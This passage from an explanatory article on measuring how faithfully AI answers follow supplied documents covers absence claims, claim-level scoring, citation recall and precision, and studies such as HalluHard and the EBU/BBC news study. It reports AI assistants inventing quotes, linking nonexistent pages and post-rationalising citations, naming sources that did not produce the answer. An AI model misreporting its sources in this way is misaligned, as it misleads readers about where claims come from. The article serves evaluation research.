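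Annotators can confirm an absence claim only by checking the whole document. If they see just the retrieved passages, they may accept a false absence claim, which makes the error rate too low. For example, when retrieval misses a company's emissions target, the model is likely to write that there is no target, and an annotator with the same passages will find nothing to contradict it. This error is the opposite of the one in *PublicHearingBR*. An ordinary claim may look unsupported because its evidence is on a page that the annotator didn't see, which makes the error rate too high.

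Annotators also need to know which label to use. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) has an unusually clear rule for claims that something is absent. Two of its authors compared 100 statements from models' explanations with the documents the models had received, such as patients' discharge notes, and labelled each statement as supported, contradicted or not stated. Their guide treats an absence claim as a claim about the document. A statement that the note doesn't mention a drug is therefore supported if the drug is missing from the note and contradicted if it appears there. "Not stated" is always the wrong label for an absence claim, because annotators can check the claim against the document.

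This convention has a large effect on the results, because Jang and colleagues counted only contradictions as errors in this part of the study. A false claim that something was absent from the document would not have counted as an error if annotators had labelled it "not stated". Jang and colleagues also made it practical to check the whole document by grouping four statements under each one, so annotators had to read it only once. The same grouping would have suited ChatReport's test, which had eleven answers about each report.

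The rule for absence claims is easy to confuse with the rule for ordinary ones. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia-style claims against collected evidence, has its automatic judge return "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence doesn't mention something. This is compatible with the rule for absence claims, which covers statements about what the report contains. If the cement company's report contains no net-zero target, the statement "the report gives no net-zero target" is supported. The report leaves "the company has no net-zero target" undecided, because the company may have announced a target elsewhere. An annotator has to notice which of the two the model wrote.

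The model usually has too little information to claim that something is absent from a report. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests whether models accept a negative answer only when the evidence is "complete for the exact scope of the question". If the evidence is partial, or complete only for a different period or organisation, the right answer is "unknown". By this standard, a model that has seen 20 passages has no grounds for saying that a 70-page report contains no target. It could say only that the passages contained none. An annotator who searches the whole report may still find that it contains no target, in which case the model's claim passes on content even though the model was guessing.

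Vague wording makes these claims even harder to check. Two careful annotators could read all of Assurant's report and disagree about whether its data on resilience are "concrete". *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studies a related problem, in which automatic judges look for important facts missing from AI-written clinical notes. When a panel re-examined the suspected errors, it confirmed 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. An automated search for a better judging prompt produced one that lists the items that should be present, so the judge checks for each item instead of searching for gaps. Human annotators could also work from a list. For the claim about Assurant, they could agree in advance that "concrete data" means a named temperature scenario, an estimated cost or a quantified loss, and then search for each.

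Ni and colleagues don't explain how their annotators handled absence claims, but the annotators may have passed most of the answers that contained them. Seven of the eleven answers about UBS included a statement that something was missing or unclear. If the test answers were similar, about 70 of ChatGPT's 110 did too. Only 18 of the 110 failed on content, so the annotators would have passed at least 52 of those 70. They may have searched the reports and confirmed that the information was missing. If they instead passed these claims because nothing in the retrieved passages contradicted them, the published content rate of 83.63% is probably too high.

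## Whole answers, sentences or single claims

A content rate depends on how much text annotators judge at a time. The model's answer about the invented cement company made three claims in two sentences. The report supports the claims about the board committee and the 12% cut in emissions, but not the one about the net-zero target. An annotator who judges whole answers fails this one. An annotator who judges sentences passes one of two (50%), and one who judges claims passes two of three (67%).

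The claims could be divided further, with each figure and date counted separately. That gives seven claims, of which the report supports five (71%). There is no agreed rule for how small a claim should be. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, judged whole sentences because they knew of no clear linguistic definition of a claim. They conceded that a sentence such as "Cats and dogs are common pets" contains more than one.

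### How claims add up to an answer

An answer has no content error only if the document supports every claim in it. If the document supports each claim with probability *p*, and errors in different claims are independent, then an answer with *k* claims has no content error with probability *p* to the power *k*.

| Claims per answer | Error-free answers if *p* is 94% | Error-free answers if *p* is 98% |
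|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 98% |
| 3 | 83% | 94% |
| 10 | 54% | 82% |
| 20 | 29% | 67% |

A model with the same accuracy on every claim could therefore have a content rate of 83% or 54%, depending on how many claims each answer makes. ChatReport's 83.63% for ChatGPT corresponds to about 94% per claim if its answers made three claims each, and about 98% if they made ten. The ChatGPT answers about Assurant and Walmart have three or four sentences, most with several details, so ten may be closer.

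A developer can raise a whole-answer rate by making the answers shorter. One of ChatReport's rules limited the number of words, although Ni and colleagues added it because longer answers tended to include details nobody had asked for. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answers containing hallucinations tended to be longer, and that checking length alone was often as good a way to detect hallucinations as more sophisticated methods. Whole-answer rates for two systems are hard to compare unless their answers are about equally long.

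### Why independence is only an approximation

For a given share of supported claims, more answers are error-free when errors tend to occur together. If answers have ten claims each and 94% of all claims are supported, the share of error-free answers can range from 40%, if no answer has more than one error, to 94%, if each answer's claims are all right or all wrong. If errors are independent, it is 54%. With three claims per answer, the range is much narrower, from 82% to 94%.

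Errors cluster partly because a model builds on its own mistakes and partly because some questions are harder than others. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), 128 of 600 responses stated a wrong fact and then made at least one further claim based on it. To illustrate the effect of difficulty, if a model gets every claim right on half the questions and 88% of claims right on the other half, its average is 94%. About 64% of its ten-claim answers would be error-free, compared with 54% if it had the same 94% accuracy on every question.

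Studies disagree about how strongly one error leads to another. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies from memory and used an automatic checker to look up each fact. Errors in neighbouring facts had a correlation of only about 0.1, and errors further apart had almost none. They also altered the opening sentences, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let the model continue. The rest of the text was 91.2% accurate, against 90.8% with the original opening. Because their correlation compares each fact with the average for its own biography, it can't show whether some biographies were worse than others throughout.

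Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found a much stronger effect. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on long outputs with a single correct version, such as the product of two matrices. When 15% of the items so far were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right. The scoring may account for part of this. It compares items by position, so a model that skips one item can lose credit for everything after it. But scoring doesn't explain all of it, because on a task of translating DNA letter by letter, planting errors in the earlier output made the model's next letter less accurate.

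An answer about a company report is more like a biography than a matrix, so one error probably has little direct effect on the next. Differences between questions probably matter more, because when retrieval misses a page, several claims in the same answer can be wrong. The formula therefore probably underestimates the share of error-free answers, especially for long answers.

Length also has an opposite effect, because *p* itself can fall as answers grow. In the biographies, accuracy fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts it could recall reliably, which may be less of a problem when the facts are in the prompt.

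### ChatReport and the search engines

ChatReport's best-known comparison is misleading, partly because of the unit of judgement. Ni and colleagues compared their 83.63% with an average of 51.5% that Liu, Zhang and Liang had found in early 2023 for four search engines that answered users' queries and cited web pages. The 51.5% is citation recall, the share of sentences fully supported by the sources cited for them.

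ChatReport's test was stricter in one respect, because a single error failed a whole answer. If the search engines' sentences had failed independently of each other, only about 14% of their three-sentence answers would have been fully supported. On the same assumption, about 94% of ChatReport's sentences would be free of errors if its answers were also three sentences long.

The search engines' test was also harder because a sentence passed only if the pages cited for it supported it, so a correct sentence with no citation failed. ChatReport's content rate ignores citations. One engine, which often gave no citations, scored 11.1%, while the other three averaged 65%. The overall average of 51.5% therefore reflects how often the engines cited anything as well as how often they made unsupported statements. Even so, an appendix to the ChatReport paper describes citation recall as "similar" to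 the content rate.

The joint rate is a closer match because it also covers sources. ChatGPT's 62.7% would be about 86% per sentence if each answer had three sentences that failed independently. Even this may understate ChatReport's performance, because an answer could fail on sources for omitting one of several supporting passages, which needn't lower citation recall.

ChatReport probably did better than the search engines on any common scale, but its task was easier. It answered eleven fixed questions, each from a single report, while the engines' queries included essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Ni and colleagues say in a footnote that the figures are "not fully comparable", and they mention the differences in unit and subject matter in their appendix. The 32-point gap doesn't measure how much more faithful ChatReport was, and it gives little reason to call 83.63% a good result.

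### What smaller units do for agreement

Ni and colleagues say *LongEval* inspired their yes-or-no labels. But the annotators in *LongEval* gave such labels to short pieces of text, and its main recommendation is to avoid judging a long text all at once.

Krishna, Bransom and colleagues began their study by surveying 162 papers on summaries of at least 150 words. In 73% of them, nobody had checked any long summaries by hand. Of the 44 papers with such checks, 37 had annotators judge each summary as a whole, and only 12 reported how well the annotators agreed.

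Krishna and colleagues then compared the two approaches on 120 summaries, some written by people and others by models that are now long out of date. The summaries covered science fiction stories from a dataset called SQuALITY and biomedical articles from PubMed. For the whole-summary approach, three annotators rated each summary's faithfulness, from 1 to 100 for the stories and on a five-point scale for the articles. For the other approach, they split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation into pieces, mostly clauses. Three annotators decided whether the source supported each piece, and a summary's score was the share of its pieces judged to be supported.

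Judging clauses made the annotators' scores much more consistent. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators fell from 18.5 to 6.8 points for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles. It fell less, from 11.7 to 9.3, for a set of article summaries written by models that couldn't copy long phrases from the source. Both approaches ranked the systems in the same order, but because the clause scores were more precise, smaller samples could be enough to tell two systems apart.

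Part of this gain comes from combining dozens of yes-or-no decisions into one score, which varies less than a single rating because individual slips partly cancel out. The benefit should be smaller for ChatReport's answers, which seem to have been about 60 words long, compared with more than 200 for these summaries. Krishna and colleagues expected little benefit for one-sentence summaries with only two or three clauses. They didn't test a yes-or-no label for a whole text, so their results don't show how much agreement ChatReport lost by using one.

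In another part of the study, highlighting relevant source sentences mostly didn't help annotators. Krishna and colleagues planted errors in 50 summaries and left 50 others unchanged. Annotators judged 93% of the clauses correctly without highlights and 92% with them, even when the researchers had picked the sentences by hand. With highlights chosen by a program, the typical time per clause rose from 41 to 48 seconds, although these highlights saved time on the first five clauses, before annotators knew the document (85 seconds instead of 116).

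Annotators found highlights useful mainly when a summary was mostly correct or nearly copied its source. If a clause is wrong, there may be no supporting sentence to highlight, and the annotator still has to search the document before rejecting the clause. ChatReport's answers often stay close to the report's wording, so highlights might have helped annotators check many of the claims, but they wouldn't have helped with claims that something is missing from the report.

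### Judging only part of an answer

Judging every clause is slow, so Krishna and colleagues calculated the effect of having each annotator judge only a random half. The summaries ranked in nearly the same order as they did with the full scores. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orders are identical, was between 0.78 and 0.89. However, the spread between annotators grew by 30–40%. For the biomedical articles, judging 30% of the clauses or fewer gave less consistent scores than rating whole summaries.

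Annotators can estimate the share of supported claims by checking a random half of the claims in each answer, but this doesn't establish whether a whole answer is free of errors. If one of ten claims is wrong, a random half misses it half the time. If each claim independently has a 94% chance of being supported, 54% of ten-claim answers are error-free, but 73% would appear to be if annotators checked only five claims in each. Krishna and colleagues warned that sampling might work less well for summaries with very few errors. They considered this a minor problem because the systems of the time made so many errors, which is less true of current models.

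The sample also has to be drawn at random from the whole answer, because errors are not spread evenly. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divided long summaries into fifths and scored how well the source supported each part. For summaries of Wikipedia text about 8,000 tokens long by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the average score was 0.76 in the first fifth, 0.61 in the last and about 0.70 across all five. Annotators who read only the first or last fifth would therefore have misjudged how well the source supported the summaries as a whole.

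A program did the scoring by comparing each fact with one piece of the source at a time, so it may have scored statements that combine several pieces too low. If closing sentences combine pieces more often, the scoring would exaggerate the decline. But scores for human-written news summaries, measured the same way, fell in the middle and recovered at the end, which suggests that much of the decline is real. The decline isn't universal, since summaries by another small model, Mistral 7B, often scored lowest at the beginning. Nor is it limited to small models. Amit and colleagues also found that models were more accurate early in an output than late, though their tasks did not involve summarising documents.

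ChatReport's answers are too short for this finding to carry over directly. But seven of its UBS answers describe something as missing or unclear, and all seven do so in the last sentence. An annotator who sampled only opening sentences would have missed these claims. Drawing some claims at random from each part of an answer would avoid this.

### What one label per answer is good for

A yes-or-no label for a whole answer doesn't show how many errors it contains or where they are, so an answer with several errors gets the same label as one with a single wrong date. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers, 22.1% of the hallucinated responses had more than one marked error.

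Annotators may also base their label for a whole answer on a general impression. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied chatbots' answers to medical questions, which were checked against medical knowledge instead of a supplied document. Annotators rated each whole answer on a three-point scale and then judged its sections, and further reviewers settled disputed sections. The correlation between an answer's overall rating and its share of faulty sections was only -0.39, where -1 would be a perfect match. Most of the longer answers with the top rating contained at least one faulty section. The extra reviewing probably explains some of this mismatch, because individual annotators also missed most of the errors when they judged sections. ChatReport's rule was stricter than an overall rating, but the labels don't show whether the annotators checked every detail.

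Still, a whole-answer label is the right measure for someone who will use an answer unedited, for example by copying it into a briefing or a database. That person needs to know how often the entire answer is safe to use, and a claim-level figure such as "94% of claims" doesn't give that rate. The label is also a reasonable way to compare systems that answer the same questions at similar length, and it doesn't require a definition of a claim.

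Judging a statement as a whole can also catch errors that careless splitting would hide. For example, GPT-4 wrongly credited a committee of Walmart's board with the leadership team's annual review of climate strategy. If an annotator splits that statement into two claims, that the committee considers the climate strategy and that Walmart reviews the strategy at least annually, the report supports both and the annotator misses the error. Annotators who label every claim can always work out the whole-answer result afterwards, provided each claim still includes who did what.

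## Deciding whether the cited sources are right

An answer can match the report in every detail and still cite the wrong page. To check for this, an annotator reads the cited passages and decides whether they contain the answer's claims.

### How a citation can fail

In the invented cement company's report, passage 31 gives the 12% cut in emissions, passage 58 describes the board committee and passage 90 is about solar panels. An answer can state the emissions cut correctly and still get the source wrong in several ways.

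| Fault | Example | How an annotator finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent source | The answer cites passage 900, but the report has only 440. | Compare the number with the list of passages. |
| Wrong passage | The answer cites only passage 90. | Read the cited passage. |
| Partial support | One sentence covers both the emissions cut and the committee but cites only passage 58. | Match each part of the sentence to the passage. |
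| Missing source | The answer cites nothing for the emissions cut. | Look for claims without a citation. |
| Padding | The answer cites passages 31, 58 and 90 for the emissions cut alone. | Read every cited passage, even after finding one that supports the claim. |

Such faults are common in real answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which journalists checked AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all gave links to pages that did not exist. Some pointed to broadcasters' own sites, and Norway's NRK noted that readers might think it had removed articles. ChatGPT's answer about China's exports contained many figures that were in neither of its sources. Asked about the name "Gulf of America", Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster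 VRT but referred to only three. The others included an article about first-class train seats and one about a mumps outbreak in 2012.

Invented sources are easy to catch when passages are numbered, because a program can reject any number that wasn't in the prompt. That should include the numbers of real passages that retrieval left out. Padding is harder to catch but usually does less harm, because the right passage is still on the list. It becomes a burden when the list is long, as when one of Perplexity's answers to NRK came with 19 links but referred to only three in its text.

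*HalluTruthQA-4K* has separate labels for a claim linked to the wrong citation, a statement credited to a source that doesn't support it, and an invented source. Any of these makes the response count as a hallucination, even if its main answer is correct, so the overall rate of 44.7% includes both content errors and source errors. Experts and reviewers agreed less on the detailed type of error (Cohen's kappa of 0.80) than on whether a response contained an error (0.92).

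A wrong reference can also be a content error. One question in the same collection asked which chapter of the Qur'an has two places for prostration. The model named the right chapter but gave the verses as 18 and 29 instead of 18 and 77. The annotators classed this as a wrong number, presumably because the verses were part of the answer. Likewise, if a user asks which page of a report contains the emissions target, a wrong page number is a content error.

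### Citation recall and citation precision

In a 2023 study of search engines, Liu and colleagues measured both citation recall (the share of statements that their cited sources fully support) and citation precision (the share of citations that support the statement they accompany). A system that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. One that made ten statements and gave only one citation, a correct one, would have 100% precision but 10% recall.

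The word "recall" is slightly misleading here. In search, it means the share of all relevant documents that a system finds, but citation recall requires only enough evidence to support each statement. If the cement company also reported its 12% cut in the chief executive's letter, an answer could cite either place and get full credit. This seems better than the rule in ChatReport's appendix, which requires all supportive sources, because a reader checking a claim needs only one good source.

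To measure recall, annotators first remove the few statements that need no source. Liu and colleagues wanted a citation for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", and made exceptions mainly for remarks about the system and questions to the user. Annotators then apply the "according to this document" test to each remaining statement, taking all its citations together.

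For precision, they also judge whether each citation gives full, partial or no support. Partial support needs a special rule. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol. One source covers only the first benefit and another only the second. Neither fully supports the sentence, but together they do, and it would be unfair to count both as wrong. The formula is therefore:

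citation precision = (*F* + *P*) / *N*

*N* is the number of citations in the answer, and *F* is the number that fully support their statement. *P* is the number that partially support their statement, counted only when the statement's citations fully support it together but none does so alone.

Suppose an answer consists of one sentence: "A board committee reviews climate risks four times a year, and emissions from the company's own operations fell by 12% between 2019 and 2022." Suppose also that passage 4, a summary, contains both facts.

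| Passages cited | Recall | Precision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 and 58 | 1/1 | 2/2 | Each supports half the sentence, and together they support all of it. |
| 58 | 0/1 | 0/1 | The emissions cut has no support. |
| 31, 58 and 90 | 1/1 | 2/3 | Passage 90 supports nothing. |
| 4, 31 and 58 | 1/1 | 1/3 | Passage 4 is enough alone, so the two partial citations don't count. |

The last result is harsh, because adding a good source to two good ones cuts precision from 100% to 33%, although the reader loses nothing. The rule also penalises redundancy inconsistently, since two citations that each support the whole sentence both count as correct.

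Scoring whole sentences can also hide an improvement. The earlier answer about the cement company had one sentence about the committee and another that combined the real emissions cut with an invented net-zero target. If the first sentence cites passage 58 and the second cites passage 90, recall and precision are both 1/2. Replacing passage 90 with passage 31 gives the emissions cut its correct source, but both scores stay at 1/2 because passage 31 supports only part of the sentence and no other citation supports the rest. If annotators scored the three claims separately, and counted the second sentence's citation once for each of its two claims, the same change would raise both scores from 1/3 to 2/3.

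These scores also depend on knowing which citation belongs to which statement. Liu and colleagues could use the markers inside each sentence, but ChatReport gave one list of citations for the whole answer. An annotator could count a claim as supported if its evidence is anywhere on the list, and a listed passage as correct if it supports any claim. This is more lenient, because annotators can't tell from a list whether the model has swapped two citations.

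Absence claims don't fit the scores. Liu and colleagues' rule requires a citation for them, but they normally have no passage to cite, so recall would penalise even the true ones and it would be better to leave them out of it. Citing a source for an absence can also mislead. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's site, 1tv.ge, and concluded that, "according to 1tv.ge", he had not. GPB pointed out to the EBU that a lack of coverage is neither confirmation nor denial.

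### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines in February and March 2023. They recruited 34 annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and gave them a qualifying test with personal feedback. The annotators rated how useful each answer seemed, from 1 to 5, and then checked its citations. They spent about four minutes on each answer with citations. One person judged each answer, except in a sample of 250 that three people judged. Pairs of annotators in that sample agreed more than 82% of the time on every question.

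| Search engine, early 2023 | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

These results describe products that are now several generations old, and NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of the queries, but they still illustrate why one score isn't enough. Liu and colleagues also combined recall and precision into their harmonic mean, F1. The F1 scores calculated from the averages in the table are nearly equal, at about 71% for Bing Chat, 70% for NeevaAI and 71% for Perplexity. But a reader who followed a citation from Bing Chat would have found support about nine times in ten, compared with about seven in ten for the other two, while Bing Chat left more of its sentences without full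 support.

Recall also varied more than precision with the type of question. Average recall was 63.4% for questions that a short Wikipedia extract could answer and 44.3% for essay questions. Average precision was 77.4% and 67.8%, respectively. Liu and colleagues suggest that recall depends on whether the search finds pages that answer the question, since a system without good evidence writes sentences that its sources don't support. With a long report, the equivalent problem would be failing to retrieve the right passages.

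Engines with more precise citations tended to seem less useful, with a correlation of -0.96. Liu and colleagues attribute this to copying, because text copied from a page is nearly always supported by that page but may not answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied material on biological evolution and cited it accurately. The example is convincing, but the correlation is weak evidence of a general trade-off because it comes from only four engines with very similar usefulness ratings.

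### Two answers with the same scores

Citation recall and precision can't show whether a problem lies in the content or only in the sources. Here are two answers about the cement company, each with three sentences and one citation per sentence.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | A board committee reviews climate risks four times a year. (58) | A board committee reviews climate risks four times a year. (58) |
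| Second sentence | Emissions from the company's own operations fell by 12% between 2019 and 2022. (90) | Emissions from the company's own operations fell by 12% between 2019 and 2022. (31) |
| Third sentence | Solar panels power the visitor centre at the head office. (90) | The company aims to reach net zero by 2040. (90) |
| Citation recall | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Citation precision | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Content error | No | Yes |

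Everything in answer A is in the report. Its only error is that the second sentence cites the passage about solar panels instead of passage 31, and changing one number would fix it. Answer B cites the right passages for its first two sentences, but nothing in the report supports the third, so that sentence must be deleted. If an investor copied both answers into a briefing without their citations, only answer B would introduce an error, by crediting the company with a commitment that isn't in its report.

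The scores are the same because both measure only whether the cited passage supports the sentence. Precision can even be higher for the worse behaviour. If answer B gave no source for the net-zero target, its recall would stay at 2/3 but its precision would rise to 2/2.

To tell the two answers apart, an annotator has to search the rest of the report, for passage 31 in one case and for any sign of the target in the other. This is feasible for 70 pages but not for the whole web, so checking only the cited pages is reasonable in a study of search engines but not in a study of answers from a supplied report.

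ChatReport's separate labels distinguish the two answers, since A passes on content and B fails. But ChatReport also counts any content error as a source error, so its labels don't record B's two correct citations. Annotators could keep that information by labelling every claim for content and then checking the citations of the supported claims. Answer A would then have three supported claims out of three, two of them with correct sources, and answer B would have two out of three, both with correct sources.

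### A different meaning of "content"

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) also split the score in two, but they define the two parts differently. They tested models on difficult questions about law, medicine, research papers and programming. Except on the programming questions, they told the models to cite a source in the text for each factual claim. They then checked for reference failures, where the cited work doesn't exist or its details are wrong, and content-grounding failures, where the cited work doesn't fully support the claim.

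In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of test questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and cited the paper that introduced it. The paper exists and the model gave its details correctly, so the reference passes. The content fails because SimpleQA's designers wanted questions whose answers would not change over time.

"Content" therefore refers to support from the cited source, whereas Ni and colleagues used it to refer to support from anywhere in the report, so the same mistake can be classified differently.

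| Mistake | ChatReport | HalluHard |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has support, but the answer cites a real source that doesn't contain it | Source error only | Content-grounding failure |
| The claim has support, but the answer cites a source that doesn't exist | Source error only | Reference failure |
| The claim has no support anywhere, and the answer cites a real source | Content error, and so also a source error | Content-grounding failure |

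Under HalluHard's rules, answers A and B would again score the same, with one content-grounding failure each. A model could get a low content score in HalluHard either by inventing facts or by stating correct facts but citing the wrong paper.

Fan and colleagues published separate rates for their research questions. The last column of this table is calculated by subtracting reference failures from all failures, which leaves the claims whose cited source was real but did not support them.

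| Model | Reference failures | Content-grounding failures | Either failure | Real source, no full support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% |

Web search removed most of the reference failures for both models. Its effect on content is harder to judge from the published rates, because almost every claim with a bad reference also counts as a content-grounding failure. The content rate therefore falls automatically when a model stops inventing papers. For GPT-5.2 thinking, the content rate fell by 22 points, but the share of all claims that cited a real source that did not fully support them hardly changed. Among only the claims with a valid reference, the share without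 full support fell from about 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 thinking and from about 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5. These calculations assume that all the published rates cover the same claims.

The gap between the two models may be partly due to the kinds of sources they cited. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited more encyclopedic sources and GPT cited more research papers, many of which were PDFs that the models couldn't open from a link. A model is likely to get details wrong when it cites a paper it couldn't open.

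Newer models have since replaced both models, and the task was harder than answering from a report. The models received no document, the questions came from the abstracts of research papers, half of them little cited, and another model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The scoring was also strict, since a claim with only partial support failed. These rates don't measure how often a model makes errors when someone gives it the text. Invented references should be rare when the only possible sources are numbered passages in the prompt.

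An automatic judge produced the rates. One model extracts the claims and their citations. The system then searches the web for each claim, in up to five rounds, and opens some of the results in full, including PDFs. It selects the most relevant parts, up to about 1,500 words, and a small OpenAI model decides whether the reference is right and whether the source supports the claim. If it can't decide, another model searches further. Reading the full text is better than relying on search-result snippets alone, as earlier judges did, but 1,500 words is a small part of a research paper. If the selection leaves out the supporting sentence, the judge may wrongly fail the claim.

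To test the judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took about ten hours. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% of the reference labels and 92.5% of the content labels. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of the reference labels and 87.9% of the content labels, so it is evidently easier to check that a source exists than that it supports a claim. If all the disagreements about content went in the same direction, they would shift a rate by about 12 points. That is too little to explain failure rates of 50% or more, but the judge's errors could easily reverse the order of two models with similar scores. The test was also small and covered only one subject area, although the judge scored legal and medical claims too.

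### What the journalists found

For the EBU and BBC study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The broadcasters' own journalists rated 2,709 answers on criteria including factual accuracy and whether the source provided supported the answer's claims. For each criterion, they could find no issues, some issues or significant issues. The study was published in October 2025, after a smaller BBC study that February. It seems to be the latest edition, since its figures still appeared in a July 2026 news report, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*.

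| Assistant, mid-2025 | Significant sourcing issues | Significant issues of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |
| All four | 31% | 45% |

Significant accuracy issues affected 20% of all answers, with rates between 18% and 22% for each of the four assistants. But Gemini did three times as badly on sourcing as the next worst assistant. A single score for accuracy and sourcing would have made Gemini look far less truthful than the others, when most of the difference was in how it credited its information.

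The EBU calls sourcing the biggest cause of significant issues, but that finding depends heavily on Gemini. The other three assistants had significant sourcing issues in an average of 18% of answers, slightly less than the rate of significant accuracy issues across all four. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers and made wrong or unverifiable sourcing claims in 54%. For example, it credited statements about the Los Angeles fires to Canada's CBC News, but none of its five links led there.

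The wording of the questions may have encouraged this. Each began with a request such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and the EBU suggests that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without using its articles. Gemini's sourcing might have looked better with questions that lacked this request. The journalists worked for the organisations that the assistants were supposed to credit, so they had expert knowledge of the material but also a stake in the result.

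"Accuracy" in this study means truth in the world, so it differs from content in ChatReport and HalluHard. In an answer to the BBC, Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006. An annotator who compared the sentence only with the article might accept it, but a journalist judging accuracy would not. The accuracy rate also includes misquotations of the cited source, so it partly overlaps with sourcing. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with those quotes. In an answer about a strike in Birmingham, Perplexity made up two quotes and reworded a third.

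The published rates don't include the share of answers with a significant issue in accuracy, sourcing or both, but it must be between 31% and 45%. The lower limit is the share with a significant sourcing issue, and the upper limit is the share with a significant issue of any kind. So between 55% and 69% of answers had no significant issue in either accuracy or sourcing. Minor issues were much more common, and only 19% of answers had no issue on any of the study's criteria.

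The BBC's own results give a rough idea of change over time. The share of answers with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% in the first round, which used answers from December 2024, to 25% in the second. Copilot's rate of significant sourcing issues fell from 27% to 10%, while Gemini's stayed at about 47%. The number of answers without any direct link fell from 25 to one. The first round covered 362 answers and the second 237, and the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first round, so small differences mean little. The drop in missing links is too large to dismiss, but a link doesn't show that the page supports the answer.

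## Whether the model used the source it cites

ChatReport's source score is supposed to show whether the model "honestly reports its references", as Ni and colleagues put it. But their annotators had only the answer, its list of sources and the report, so they could not observe how the model produced the answer. An annotator can tell whether passage 31 supports the statement that the cement company's emissions fell by 12%, but not whether the model took the figure from passage 31, took it from another passage that repeats it, or learned it in training and listed passage 31 because it matched.

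### Two citations that look the same

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give this difference a name. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved passages.) A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The document is one of those retrieved for the model.
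- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

Their main example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" Document 1 says the capital is Berlin, and document 2 says Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" in every case below.

| How the model arrived at its answer and citation | Document cited | Correct | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
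| It took the answer from document 1. | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| It knew the answer from training and found that document 1 agreed. | 1 | Yes | No |
| It knew the answer from training and found the word "Berlin" in document 2. | 2 | No | No |

An annotator can catch the error in the citation of document 2 by reading the document, but can't tell the two citations of document 1 apart because they are identical. Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from memory and then finds a document to go with the answer. Some systems are designed to write the answer and then run a separate search for sources, so their citations can be correct but not faithful.

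### The planting test

To find out what a citation depends on, researchers have to change the documents and see how the model reacts. Wallat and colleagues reasoned that irrelevant additions shouldn't affect a faithful citation as long as the answer stays the same. Their test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from several passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words of the answer into a passage that the model did not cite for those words.
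3. The model answers the same question again, with the altered passage in its prompt.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

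Wallat and colleagues ran the test on Command R+, a large model that Cohere had trained to answer from retrieved documents. They gave it real users' questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. The copied text was usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin".

| Passage that received the copied words | How often Command R+ cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A relevant passage that the model had not cited | 57% |
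| A passage that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

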